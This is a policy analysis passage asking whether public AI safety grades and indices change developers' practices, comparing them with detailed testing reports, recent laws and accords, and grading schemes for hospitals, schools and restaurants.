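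The experiment tested a warning about one fault, not a safety grade, and it compared labels on a single system instead of asking people to choose between systems with different grades. Privacy notices also failed to change behaviour when people had nothing to compare. People were less inclined to return, which suggests that a label might matter more if they could easily switch to a better-rated assistant.

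### What have detailed reports and tests done?

Detailed testing appears to have had larger effects than any grade. The Future of Life Institute lists the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos among the abilities that companies themselves judged too serious to release without strong restrictions. The public later got a successor with safeguards, Fable 5. If the test results led to those restrictions, testing changed a release. But Anthropic had the results without needing a published report, so this is evidence that testing can change behaviour, not that publishing the results does.

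In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. It isn't clear whether the system cards influenced these decisions, since officials could also have relied on private briefings or news reports. The overall grade probably didn't influence them, because Anthropic had the best one in the index.

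Comparing tests with grades is a little unfair, because tests produce new information about a model, whereas the AI Safety Index mostly summarises existing information. A grade based on the same tests might have alarmed officials just as much. No developer has released a model with only a detailed report in one place and a grade in another, so there is no way to separate the effect of the format from that of the content.

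Many detailed reports are also incomplete or late. Wan and colleagues found that only 4 of 13 companies both tested a model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company, so the completed tests came too late to prevent any harm during that period.

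### What does the law require?

Legislators have mostly asked for documents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data but, according to Wan and colleagues, little else. Their duties under the Act took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. The accompanying code of practice offers companies one way to comply and encourages them to consider publishing their other documents. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index had signed the code in full, and xAI had signed part of it.

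California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have also passed laws on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions to show what companies already have to do. Wan and colleagues add that policymakers in the United States and Europe have required companies to write and publish *risk thresholds*, the levels of danger at which they would add safeguards or hold a model back. Neither source describes a duty to publish a summary grade under any of these laws.

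Six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should have an outside party assess its safety practices and report to an independent committee of its board. This could produce better evidence than any index has had, but the commitments as described do not include publishing the assessments.

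Even without grades, these rules seem to have changed what companies write. After the European code listed harmful manipulation as a serious risk, Google added it to its safety framework. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence of the code's influence. That is plausible, though one of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the code.

An index can also affect companies by influencing the law. Wan and colleagues say that the European Union's transparency rules and a bill in the US Congress drew on the first Transparency Index. Legislators would have needed its list of indicators more than its scores, because a law has to state exactly what a company must disclose.

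AI safety indices may also influence developers through campaigners, even if customers never read them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes research by Kogen on Ranking Digital Rights, an earlier index of technology companies. Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had helped social movements by giving them clear and newsworthy information.

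### Do the conditions that helped elsewhere hold for AI?

Grades in other sectors have worked better when somebody checked the data, users had better options and saw the grade when they chose, and a bad grade had consequences. Of these conditions, AI best meets the one about options. Substantial shares of the managers in Morning Consult's survey were open to changing their AI platform, and they would not have to wait for a bed to open up, as nursing-home residents do. But no company has an overall grade above C+, so a customer who switches to a company with better safety practices may still not get good ones.

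The data behind AI safety grades are weaker than those behind nursing home grades, for which CMS sends inspectors and uses payroll records. Most public information on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica. Gray Swan's tracker tests models independently, but outside tests cannot show who inside a company has the power to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company allows a truly independent review of its safety tests. Developers also pay some outside testers, who may therefore hesitate to publish bad results.

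A company buying AI has to look up a safety grade on the publisher's website, whereas diners in Los Angeles see a hygiene grade at the restaurant door. The company may never make a separate decision about AI. Participants in techUK's workshop reported that suppliers regularly switch on AI features in products that customers already use, sometimes without telling them. Purchasing departments could help, as hospital discharge planners might, by giving their colleagues a shortlist of products that meet a safety standard. Participants also noted growing interest in certifying individual products, which would suit such a shortlist better than a grade for the company that makes them.

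A bad AI grade has few formal consequences. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over a zero-star rating, and New York could close a school that received an F. The laws and accord described above do not penalise xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral for the F grades they received in July 2026.

Grades could still influence AI developers through their reputations. The AI Safety Index meets Bevan and Hamblin's four conditions reasonably well, since it ranks companies, gives them clear grades, attracts press coverage and comes out repeatedly. Reputational pressure made hospitals in Wisconsin try harder, but their managers had to face neighbours, donors and local recruits who had seen the report. An AI company with customers around the world may find a bad grade easier to tolerate, especially when its rivals' grades are poor too.

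A large public purchaser could give safety grades consequences by requiring a minimum grade in some of its contracts. If it introduced the rule in a few departments at a time, in random order, researchers could see whether the rule changed what those departments bought. Developers might not change their models for a single purchaser.
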